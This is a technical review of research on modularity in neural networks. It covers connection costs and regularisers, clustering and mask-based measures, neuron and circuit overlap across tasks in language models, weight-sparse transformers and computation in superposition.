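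*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that alternating targets did not increase modularity in models of gene networks, whatever the parameters. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that the common way to mutate a connection, adding a random number to its strength, leads to modules only in special situations.

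### A cost on connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) used the eight-pixel retina but kept the goal fixed. In 50 runs, they selected networks only for correct answers. In another 50, they also selected for low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This second criterion affected selection a quarter of the time. Each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations.

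They measured modularity with a standard score, Q, which compares the number of connections within groups with the number expected in a random network. For the last two rows of the table, they took networks that already solved one problem perfectly and counted the generations they needed to solve the other:

| Result | Correct answers only | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
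| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of wiring cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly across the whole range, which helps explain why selection for correct answers alone does not lead to modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest wiring cost were highly modular. Changing the goals often enough also produced modular networks, and combining changing goals with selection for low wiring cost produced more modularity than either alone.

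An interface makes a program longer, but in a network every connection between two groups adds to the wiring cost, which directly favors narrow interfaces. This happens even when the task has no natural parts. When Clune and colleagues gave networks a problem that depends on all eight pixels together, the connection cost still raised Q, though less than on the original task. A high Q is therefore weak evidence that the clusters do different jobs.

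A connection cost also does not make a network reuse its modules. In one test, networks had to compute the exclusive-or (whether exactly one of two inputs is on) for five separate pairs of inputs. Nearly every run with the connection cost produced a separate module for each pair, and almost no run without it did. A short program could contain one exclusive-or routine and call it five times, but these networks had five modules for the same function.

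Connection costs can also arrange modules into levels. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that even when the task was hierarchical, networks evolved a hierarchy of modules only when connections had a cost. But networks do not always become more modular as their connection costs fall. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026), recurrent networks evolved to forecast chaotic systems, and their connection costs fell sharply while their modularity stayed within a narrow range.

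### Networks trained by gradient descent

Modern networks learn by gradient descent, often with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. This penalty does not favour modules. Suppose two hidden neurons hold the quantities u and v, and each of two outputs needs one of them. Two connections of weight 1 are enough, and the squared weights add up to 2. If the neurons hold (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 instead, the outputs need four connections with weights of magnitude about 0.71, and the squared weights again add up to 2. But the sum of the absolute values rises from 2 to 2.83, so an L1 penalty, which penalises this sum, favours keeping u and v in separate neurons.

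In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a network to compute four unrelated functions, each of a separate input. Mixing the inputs had no benefit, but ordinary gradient descent found solutions that mixed them and separated them again later. Adding noise of a fixed size to the neurons did not prevent this, and Qian and colleagues showed mathematically that such noise has the same effect as weight decay. When the noise grew with each neuron's activity, the network developed four separate channels.

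They then derived a penalty that produces modules without any noise. For a network with one hidden layer, it is proportional to

Σ W² · |h|^α

The sum is over all outgoing connections, W is the weight of a connection, h is the activity of the neuron it comes from, and α is at least 1. A strongly active neuron with many outgoing connections therefore incurs a large penalty. This penalty does not make modules easy to discover, because the amount of training data needed to find them grows exponentially with the number of independent inputs. But networks that were modular from the start were more robust to noise and generalised far beyond their training data.

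Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, chose tasks that could share computation, whereas the four functions had nothing to share. Their network received two numbers, a and b, and had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with separate outputs for each. They trained it with L1 penalties of different strengths. To find the weights that mattered for each task, they silenced weights one at a time and measured the change in the output. They then kept only the most important weights for one task and silenced the rest. The remaining network still did that task well but did worse on the others.

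Shi and colleagues also scored how strongly the important weights in each layer specialised in single tasks. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score after training was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. Weights in the first layer stayed much less specialised, and still served several tasks. A squared-weight penalty of the same nominal strength gave larger subnetworks that preserved their tasks less well. Some specialisation near the end of the network is expected because the tasks have separate outputs, but the runs without a penalty had separate outputs too, so these alone don't explain the higher score.

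Shi and colleagues also connected the extracted parts along new pathways and rebuilt the composite calculation without retraining. The parts can therefore be reused, but the researchers made the new connections, so the original network may not have reused its parts this way.

Wiring cost has a similar effect. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), networks learn positions for their neurons. In networks with a wiring cost on long connections, modularity kept rising as the penalty became stronger, but it peaked earlier in networks without this cost.

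*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies a connection cost to policies trained by reinforcement learning. As the cost increased, separate modules emerged for moving along the X and Y axes. This split followed the layout of the task and did not separate a world model from a planner. At higher costs, the networks used only information about the goal, and beyond a certain point their reward collapsed.

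## Measured modularity in trained neural networks

Wiring costs and special penalties can push a network towards modules, but most networks are trained without them. To find out whether these networks divide into modules anyway, some researchers use only the weights to look for groups of neurons that are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest. Others identify the weights or neurons that each task depends on and compare them between tasks.

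### Cutting a network into groups

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used a score called the normalised cut, or n-cut. It treats the network as a graph in which the strength of each connection is the absolute value of its weight. For a group of neurons X, let cut(X) be the total strength of the connections that leave the group. Let vol(X) be the total strength of all connections of its neurons, so that a connection inside the group counts twice, once for each end. For a division into k groups,

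n-cut = cut(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + cut(X_k)/vol(X_k)

For example, a network might have an upper and a lower input, an upper and a lower hidden neuron, and an upper and a lower output. Each connection within a row has strength 4, and each of the four diagonal connections between the rows has strength 1. If each row is a group, the four diagonals cross the boundary, so the cut is 4. The volume of each row is 2 × (4 + 4) + 4 = 20, and the n-cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.2, which is the probability of leaving a randomly chosen group when following one of its connections, chosen in proportion to strength.

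A few large weights can produce a low n-cut by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again. In the six-unit network, each layer has two weights of 4 and two of 1, which gives 36 arrangements. The lowest n-cut among them is 0.4, and six arrangements reach it. A random arrangement therefore matches the original one time in six, so the original's low n-cut is no evidence of organisation. In two of the six, the best groups make no functional sense, because one of them joins both inputs to a hidden neuron that barely affects the outputs.

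Real networks have far more neurons, so the comparison is more informative. Finding the best way to divide a network is intractable, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate algorithm to divide each one into 12 groups. They compared most networks with 50 shuffled versions each. The table shows averages for some of their networks. Pruning removed 90% of the weights, and dropout switches off random neurons during training.

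| Network | n-cut | n-cut when shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned, with an L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
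| Fully connected, random images and labels, pruned | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

Even the most clustered network in the table has weakly separated groups. Dividing its n-cut of 8.35 by the 12 groups gives a 70% chance of leaving a group, compared with 77% for the shuffled versions. Six larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, though some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50's n-cut, for example, was 4.13, compared with 4.19 after shuffling.

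The networks in the last row of the table memorised 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. This task offers nothing general to learn and no subproblem to reuse, yet the networks clustered about as well as those that recognised digits. When there were too many random images to memorise, the networks clustered no better than their shuffles. Clustering therefore seems to accompany learning of any kind, including rote learning, so a good score does not by itself show that a network has learned anything general or reusable.

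Filan and colleagues also tested whether the groups have different functions. They placed two digits side by side and trained networks to output the sum of the digits modulo 10, which a network can compute by recognising each digit separately. The pruned networks had an n-cut of 8.46, well below the 9.18 of their shuffled versions. When both images always showed the same digit, the gap was only 0.11. They also trained networks on a mixture of two unrelated tasks, recognising digits and counting vertical lines. If separate regions had handled the two tasks, the n-cut should have been lower than for either task alone, but it fell between them.

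Networks can be much more clustered than the ones ordinary training finds. When Filan and colleagues weakened the connections between ten random groups of neurons before training, the final n-cut after pruning was 5.75, with almost the same accuracy on digits. The n-cut measures structural modularity, as Béna and Goodman define it. A low n-cut shows only that the neurons fall into groups with weak connections between them. Even a weak connection can carry a lot of information, so the interface between groups may not be narrow.

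### Masks and the reuse of an operation

Csordás and colleagues start from a function instead of the wiring, and train a mask that keeps only the weights the function needs. They give each weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. They then repeatedly draw a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities, multiply the weights by it, measure the error, and adjust the probabilities. The adjustment uses a smooth approximation because a choice between zero and one has no useful gradient. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. It contains only zeros and ones because fractions could rescale the weights and teach the network something new.

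The intersection over union, or Jaccard index, of two masks is the number of weights in both divided by the number in at least one. In a network that could add or multiply two numbers, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The index could therefore be at most 1/3.8, or 26%, which it would reach if multiplication used every weight that addition used. Csordás and colleagues also divided the overlap by the size of the smaller mask, which would give 100% in that case.

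Their LSTM learned addition twice, once for each of two separate pairs of numbers. It did so even when it received one pair at a time and therefore did not need two adders. In that case, deleting the weights for the first pair left 96% accuracy on the second and 4% on the first. A feedforward network, also given one pair at a time, kept 94% on the second pair and 20% on the first. Addition and multiplication, which used the same input and output neurons, shared weights mainly in the first and last layers. Sharing thus depended more on which input and output neurons the network used than on which operation it performed.

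Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle to reuse. To reuse an adder, a network has to convert numbers from different places to the same format and send each result to the right output. Ordinary weights have to do this routing and the calculation at the same time.

Csordás and colleagues made reuse easier in another experiment, where a network learned to recognise digits under a series of fixed scramblings of the pixels. They gave the network a new first layer for each task and froze the later weights that earlier tasks had used. The new layer could undo the scrambling, so the old later layers could work unchanged. The network still mostly used free weights for each new task, and shared old ones only when the free ones ran out. There was substantial sharing in later layers when the mask started with a strong preference for old weights, so training had failed to find an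 available solution.

Csordás and colleagues found similar duplication in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves. After the networks had learned every combination, the team trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other commands appeared in combinations. The mask deleted almost half of the output weights for jumping, and the remaining network did badly on combinations with "jump". Those combinations had their own weights, although they followed the same rules as combinations of other commands.

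Masks measure modules by removal, not by what passes between two sets of weights.

### Overlapping neurons in large language models

Later studies have found specialisation in larger networks and on more natural tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Dobs and colleagues in which a network trained to recognise both faces and objects developed a separate subnetwork for each. The paper's own study covers six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It uses 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: 8 language tasks, 20 formal ones (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 about the physical world and 9 about people.

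Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues gave every neuron in the feed-forward layers a score:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron scores highly if it responds to the difference between the two problems and influences the answer. This method, attribution patching, approximates the effect of swapping in each neuron's activation from the alternative problem, without a separate experiment for every neuron. For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

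They then computed the Jaccard index for every pair of the 46 tasks and averaged it across the models. The mean index was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, two tasks in the same domain therefore share about 23% of their top neurons, and two tasks in different domains share about 6%. Two random sets of this size would have an index of only about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

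To test whether the domains matter, Han and colleagues kept the matrix fixed and shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times. With four tasks in two domains of two, even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in three. With 46 tasks, the difference between 12.9% and 3.0% was far outside the range that the shuffled labels produced (p < 0.0001). Each model passed the test separately. A clustering algorithm without the labels also largely recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match).

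For a causal test, they took the top neurons of one task and interfered with them while the model worked on another. They replaced each neuron's activation with the one it would have had on the alternative version of the problem. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The results by domain, with accuracy losses in percentage points:

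| Domain of the neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on tasks in the domain | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference in losses was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning. Language and formal reasoning therefore show a double dissociation.

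The size of the losses depends heavily on the intervention. Activations from the alternative problem push the model towards a wrong answer. In one model, Han and colleagues instead fixed the neurons at their average activation, which removes their information without adding misleading information. The loss within a domain fell to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language, and just under 2 for physical and social reasoning. Losses on other tasks were about 0.6 points. Losses were still larger within a domain than outside it, but the model can mostly do without these neurons, so they don't make up the whole of any module.

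The separation also weakens when one includes more neurons. Within-domain overlap is 5.4 times as high as cross-domain overlap for the top 0.05% of neurons but only 1.4 times as high for the top 5%. Part of this decline is unavoidable because larger sets overlap more. Still, interfering with the top 5% in one model lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points elsewhere, so the most specialised neurons seem to operate alongside many that domains share.

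The wording of the tasks explains only part of the result. Similarity between the prompts recovered the domains much less well than the neurons did; the best of four similarity measures reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.39. GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that fails the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. These controls do not fully rule out an effect of the answers, because Han and colleagues measured neurons at the last position before the answer, where some may only help to produce a number or a verb.

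This study measures modularity by removing neurons, and its high scores show that the neurons form groups. These groups can still exchange a great deal of information, because all the neurons read from and write to the residual stream, a shared channel that runs through every layer of a transformer. The groups also correspond to broad domains, not to a planner and a world model. Showing whether two tasks in one domain run the same computation requires comparing their circuits.

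### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call a representation fractured if it handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled if functions that should be independent interfere with each other. A model can keep arithmetic separate from grammar and still be fractured, if it has several disconnected mechanisms for addition. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to produce both fracture and entanglement.

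Their main example is a network that draws a skull. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's complete behaviour, and two networks that draw the same picture are like two programs that print the same string.

The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing favourites from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and gradually added neurons and connections. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then trained the same layered architecture from random weights to copy the skull. After 100,000 steps of gradient descent, its picture looked identical to the original.

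Each neuron's activity across all pixels also forms a picture, and these pictures show how each network builds the skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. This network has only 24 distinct activity patterns. The trained network has many more, mostly irregular patches, and does not represent the two sides as symmetric until the output layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while such changes in the trained network distort the picture and usually break its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple.

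The trained network still looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues examined the main directions of variation in its activity and when they changed its weights in random directions. They ran these checks because the network could have been orderly in combinations of neurons, like u and v spread over two neurons. The results make a simple rotation an unlikely explanation for this disorder, although a more complicated recoding could still exist.

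Kumar and colleagues judge modularity by whether one feature can be changed without affecting the others, and whether the network uses the same representation for both sides of a symmetric picture. A weight that controls only the mouth in a picture comes close to a narrow interface. But they compared only three small pictures, mostly by eye, and did not measure the number or width of the interfaces, so their results are hard to compare with those from language models.

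The experiment is stronger evidence about what training finds than about what short programs look like. The trained network had the same architecture as the evolved one, so it could have represented the evolved solution exactly, but gradient descent did not find that solution. The evolved solution was tidier and, because it uses fewer distinct patterns, probably more compact. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery matters, because the skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a face. When Woolley and Stanley earlier ran evolution with a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, it produced larger networks than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm.

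Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model may answer correctly and still be fractured inside, as the skull shows, but then its answers cannot show whether it is fractured. A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026), proposes an additional training objective, based on an autoencoder, to encourage the kind of regularity found in Picbreeder networks.

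### Transformers with few connections

Removing most connections is a more direct way to limit entanglement. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

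They tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask to find the circuit, the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. At equal performance on the training data, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense one. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. Each test covered only one task, so the results do not show that a circuit is useless for other tasks.

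Gao and colleagues also counted the connections between parts of three circuits and the rest of the network, which is the closest these studies come to measuring an interface. Even a small circuit can have many such connections. The main components of the circuit for closing strings had 41 connections in total, of which the circuit used 9. The components that track whether a variable is a set or a string had 100. In a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested, the main components had 283, and parts left out of the simplified explanation had another 1,217.

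The circuits also helped to predict mistakes. The circuit for nested lists averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The complete model failed on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models use a related mechanism, even if their circuits are harder to isolate.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of comparable ability. Among models of the same total size, sparser ones had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable, and they do not expect such models to match the most capable ones.

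Favoring few connections is also different from favoring a short description. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it predicted better and had smaller circuits. But the larger model takes more bits to describe, because each nonzero weight has more possible positions.

Compact circuits can overlap. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that one can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in dense models, but notes that the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

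## Reuse of circuits across tasks in language models

If a language model used one planner for several tasks, the circuits for those tasks should share parts. Many studies find that circuits overlap, but two circuits can share parts without sharing any operation, and separate parts can perform the same operation.

### Finding a circuit

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. These components read from and add to the residual stream, so each one can affect every later one.

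To find the components that matter for a task, researchers run the model on a normal input and on a slightly altered one with a different right answer. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". They then rerun the normal input, replacing one head's output with its output on the altered input. If this makes "are" less likely relative to "is", the head carries information used for the task. This method, activation patching, measures the head's total effect on the answer, both direct and through later components. Path patching separates the two by holding the other later components at their original values. Large studies usually approximate these effects with attribution patching, as Han and colleagues did. The highest-scoring components or connections form the circuit.

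Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces. The circuit's connections keep their normal values, and every other connection gets its value from the altered input. If m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m on the altered input) / (m on the normal input − m on the altered input)

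For example, if m is 4 on the normal input, −2 on the altered one and 2.5 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the excluded connections lower the score of the right answer.

Most studies score the overlap of two circuits by their intersection over union, or Jaccard index. Two random circuits that each contain a tenth of all parts score about 0.05. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) provides a more useful baseline by comparing circuits for variants of one task. The top connections of these circuits had average scores between 0.30 and 0.66, so a score of 0.5 for two different tasks may be as high as one could expect even if they were the same task. Overlap also doesn't guarantee that one circuit can replace another. The circuits for two variants of a task about matching entities with their attributes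 scored 0.46, but one variant's circuit was only 39% faithful on the other variant, whose own circuit reached 93%.

### Two copying tasks in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, gave early evidence that a model can reuse a whole chain of attention heads. One of their tasks was indirect object identification. In a typical example, Matthew and Robert spend time together, Robert gives a ring to someone, and the next word should be "Matthew". GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name to the other one. Its circuit works in three steps:

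1. Some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

A "negative mover" head also directly lowers the score of the repeated name.

In the other task, the model had to name the colour of one of three listed objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. It again detected a repeated word, here "pencil", and mover heads again copied the answer. But "content gatherer" heads, rather than inhibition heads, passed the mover heads information about which object the question was about. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78%) belonged to both.

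GPT-2 Medium always output one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't help rule out the wrong ones. When they forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head.

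The researchers gave the heads information about which colours were wrong, so the higher accuracy is unsurprising. It is more informative that the mover heads, which had not been changed directly, attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the circuit for names. This suggests that the mover heads use the same signal in the same way in both tasks.

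However, two circuits can contain the same head for other reasons. The head may help with something almost every task needs, such as recognising words. Or training may have packed different operations for the two tasks into that one head. Merullo and colleagues point out that a known circuit for comparing numbers shares almost no heads with the one for names, but this low overlap was in the smaller GPT-2 model. They also looked only for attention heads, not MLP blocks.

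### Parts that every task needs

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a task's circuit matters more for that task than for others. They used five models and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the task with names, a multiple-choice task about copying colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each example they took the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its examples. They then deleted each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on every task. They also repeated the whole procedure with single MLP neurons instead of whole components:

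| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one example's circuit that the task's circuit covers | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by deleting a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

When circuits were defined as sets of whole components, deleting an unrelated task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as deleting that task's own circuit. The circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap score of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen of these were MLP blocks, which make up only about 4% of the model's components. The other three were attention heads. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task was.

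The parts that circuits share seem to be general-purpose. Even the parts that belonged to only one of two circuits were rarely specific to that circuit's task. Addition was the exception, since deleting the parts found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

The circuits made of neurons were much more specific to each task, and only the two closely related sets of science questions shared many neurons. But these circuits cover only about 4% of the neurons that matter in a typical example, so they explain little of how the model does the task as a whole. The overlap scores also depend on the method used to find the circuits. When Li and Subramani used two different methods on the same task, the resulting circuits had an overlap of only 0.23, which is lower than the overlap between circuits found with one method for two different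 tasks.

### Running one task's circuit on another

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, measured whether a circuit found on one task works on another. They kept only the connections in the first task's circuit intact and computed faithfulness on the second task's inputs. The comparison covered ten tasks and five models, and most circuits contained the top 2.5% of connections.

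The circuits depended more on the task than on the wording. Similar circuits calculated 2 * 1 + 3 whether the problem was written in digits or in words, but a different circuit spelled out the expression without calculating it. Circuits for calculation worked poorly on grammar tasks, and vice versa.

Two of the tasks seemed especially likely to share an operation because both require working out which elements belong together. One asked which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first, and the other asked for the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence. Neither task's circuit could do the other task. The circuit for calculation did not fully work for finding the first step either. These models may calculate without a separate parsing step, although a parser might seem a natural reusable part of a program that does arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues suggest that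 the models may use memorised results or heuristics.

The size of a circuit affects this test. In one model, the circuit for spelling out expressions also worked fairly well for calculation. This was probably because it contained unnecessary connections, since smaller circuits, each just large enough for a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task, transferred less. Kisako and colleagues also found that some circuits with few connections in common still transferred to some extent, and warn that low overlap does not imply independence.

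*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits found on different ranges of input to one task have different connections, but each circuit also works on the other inputs, and their internal representations are interchangeable. It calls this "phantom specialization". *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that six instruction-following tasks have a similar division of labour, with neurons storing and executing instructions and attention heads routing them, but the most important heads and neurons overlap little between tasks.

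The evidence for a shared operation is stronger when overlap and transfer are both high. In *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a protein model's circuit for finding approximate repeats in a sequence overlapped heavily with its circuits for exact repeats, and had a faithfulness above 1 when tested on the exact-repeat tasks. Because these tasks are close variants, the result is much weaker evidence that distant tasks share operations.

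### Whether a shared head keeps its role

A head that matters for two tasks may affect them differently. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports a head that raises the score of the right answer on an antonym task but lowers it on two tasks about rules. A circuit diagram that shows only importance would mark this head as shared.

Mohapatra and Bassett (*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, 2026) changed the task while keeping the information in the prompt the same. Each prompt stated whether three links, A→B, B→C and A→C, were present. One question asked whether A→B and B→C were both present, forming a path, and the other asked whether A→C was present. They slightly shifted the output of one attention head and measured the response in later heads. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, switching from the first question to the second more than doubled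 the head's influence on one later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. Its influence on another changed from −0.0145 to 0.0010.

In a second experiment, the questions asked only whether fact 1 or fact 2 was present. Adding a fixed vector to the early activations of Gemma-2-9B or Qwen3-14B made the model answer the question about the other fact, without any change to the written question. This worked on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Two later heads also switched which fact they mainly responded to. In Gemma, the newly relevant fact's share of their response rose by 79 and 97 percentage points. Restoring either head's earlier output undid less than 2% of the effect on the answer, so the switch must have involved many other components.

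The second experiment is compatible with reuse, because a subroutine that looks up whichever fact the program requests would also respond to different facts when the requests differ. The first experiment compares two different operations, so its results fit less easily with a head having a fixed role. But a head could still do the same thing in both tasks while later components use its output differently.

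### A common core for judging text

Language models often grade the output of other models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied how five models rate grammar, logical entailment, sentence similarity, answer quality and review sentiment. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two of these tasks shared at least about half of their components.

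For each kind of judgement, they compared a circuit for giving a rating from 1 to 5 with one for giving a verdict such as yes or no. They called the common part the latent evaluator. Deleting it destroyed the models' ability to judge. To test whether it was just general infrastructure, they also measured how much deleting it reduced accuracy on questions of fact, compared with deleting random sets of components of the same size. In Qwen2.5-7B, deleting the evaluator reduced accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, while deleting random sets reduced it to about 20%. The evaluator is thus more specialised than a random set, but the 30-point loss shows that it is far from cleanly separated from factual knowledge. In Gemma-3-12B, deleting the evaluator reduced accuracy from 79% to 18%, compared with about 56% for random sets, so judging and factual knowledge seem to depend on the same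 components.

Feldhus and colleagues then copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt that gets the top rating into a prompt that asks for a verdict and would normally get a negative one. If both formats use the same evaluation, the verdict should become positive. The table shows how often it did, in percent:

| Model | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 66.4 |
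| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.0 | 5.1 | 31.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.7 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.7 | 96.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2 | not reported | 0.0 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed to "Yes" or "Entailment" and never to "5", so the evaluator passed on a judgement and not just the word for the top rating. In the other models the transfer mostly failed. Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures to later parts of the models that turn the judgement into an answer, partly because shifting the activations along a single direction still changed the output. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activity might also depend on the format in these cases. The evidence for a common evaluation is strong in one model and mixed in the rest.

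### Different operations in the same neurons

A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and these directions are nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so reading one feature picks up about 3% of another. The total interference from other features stays small if few features are active at once.

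Networks can also compute with features stored this way. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed how a network of width n can carry out sparse logical circuits of width about n^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network 10,000 neurons wide, that is a circuit width of about a million. *Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 post from Apollo Research, extended the idea from logical operations to arbitrary small networks. Its calculations underestimated how errors grow from layer to layer, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrected them in 2025.

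Suppose the large network has D neurons per layer, each small circuit has d, and at most z circuits are active on any input. The number of circuits that fit is then about

T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

up to logarithmic factors. With D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 3, this gives about 110,000 circuits, whereas only 1,000 would fit if each had its own neurons. The formula leaves out constants, which may matter a great deal. In the discussion of *Rotations in Superposition*, which tested the framework with hand-coded networks, the approach worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004. That would allow 4,000 circuits in this example.

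A layer can store far more features than it can use in calculations. The number it can store grows exponentially with D, but the number of circuits grows only as D². A circuit's weights stay in the network even when the circuit is inactive, so signals from active circuits leak into it, pass through its weights and return as noise in the next layer.

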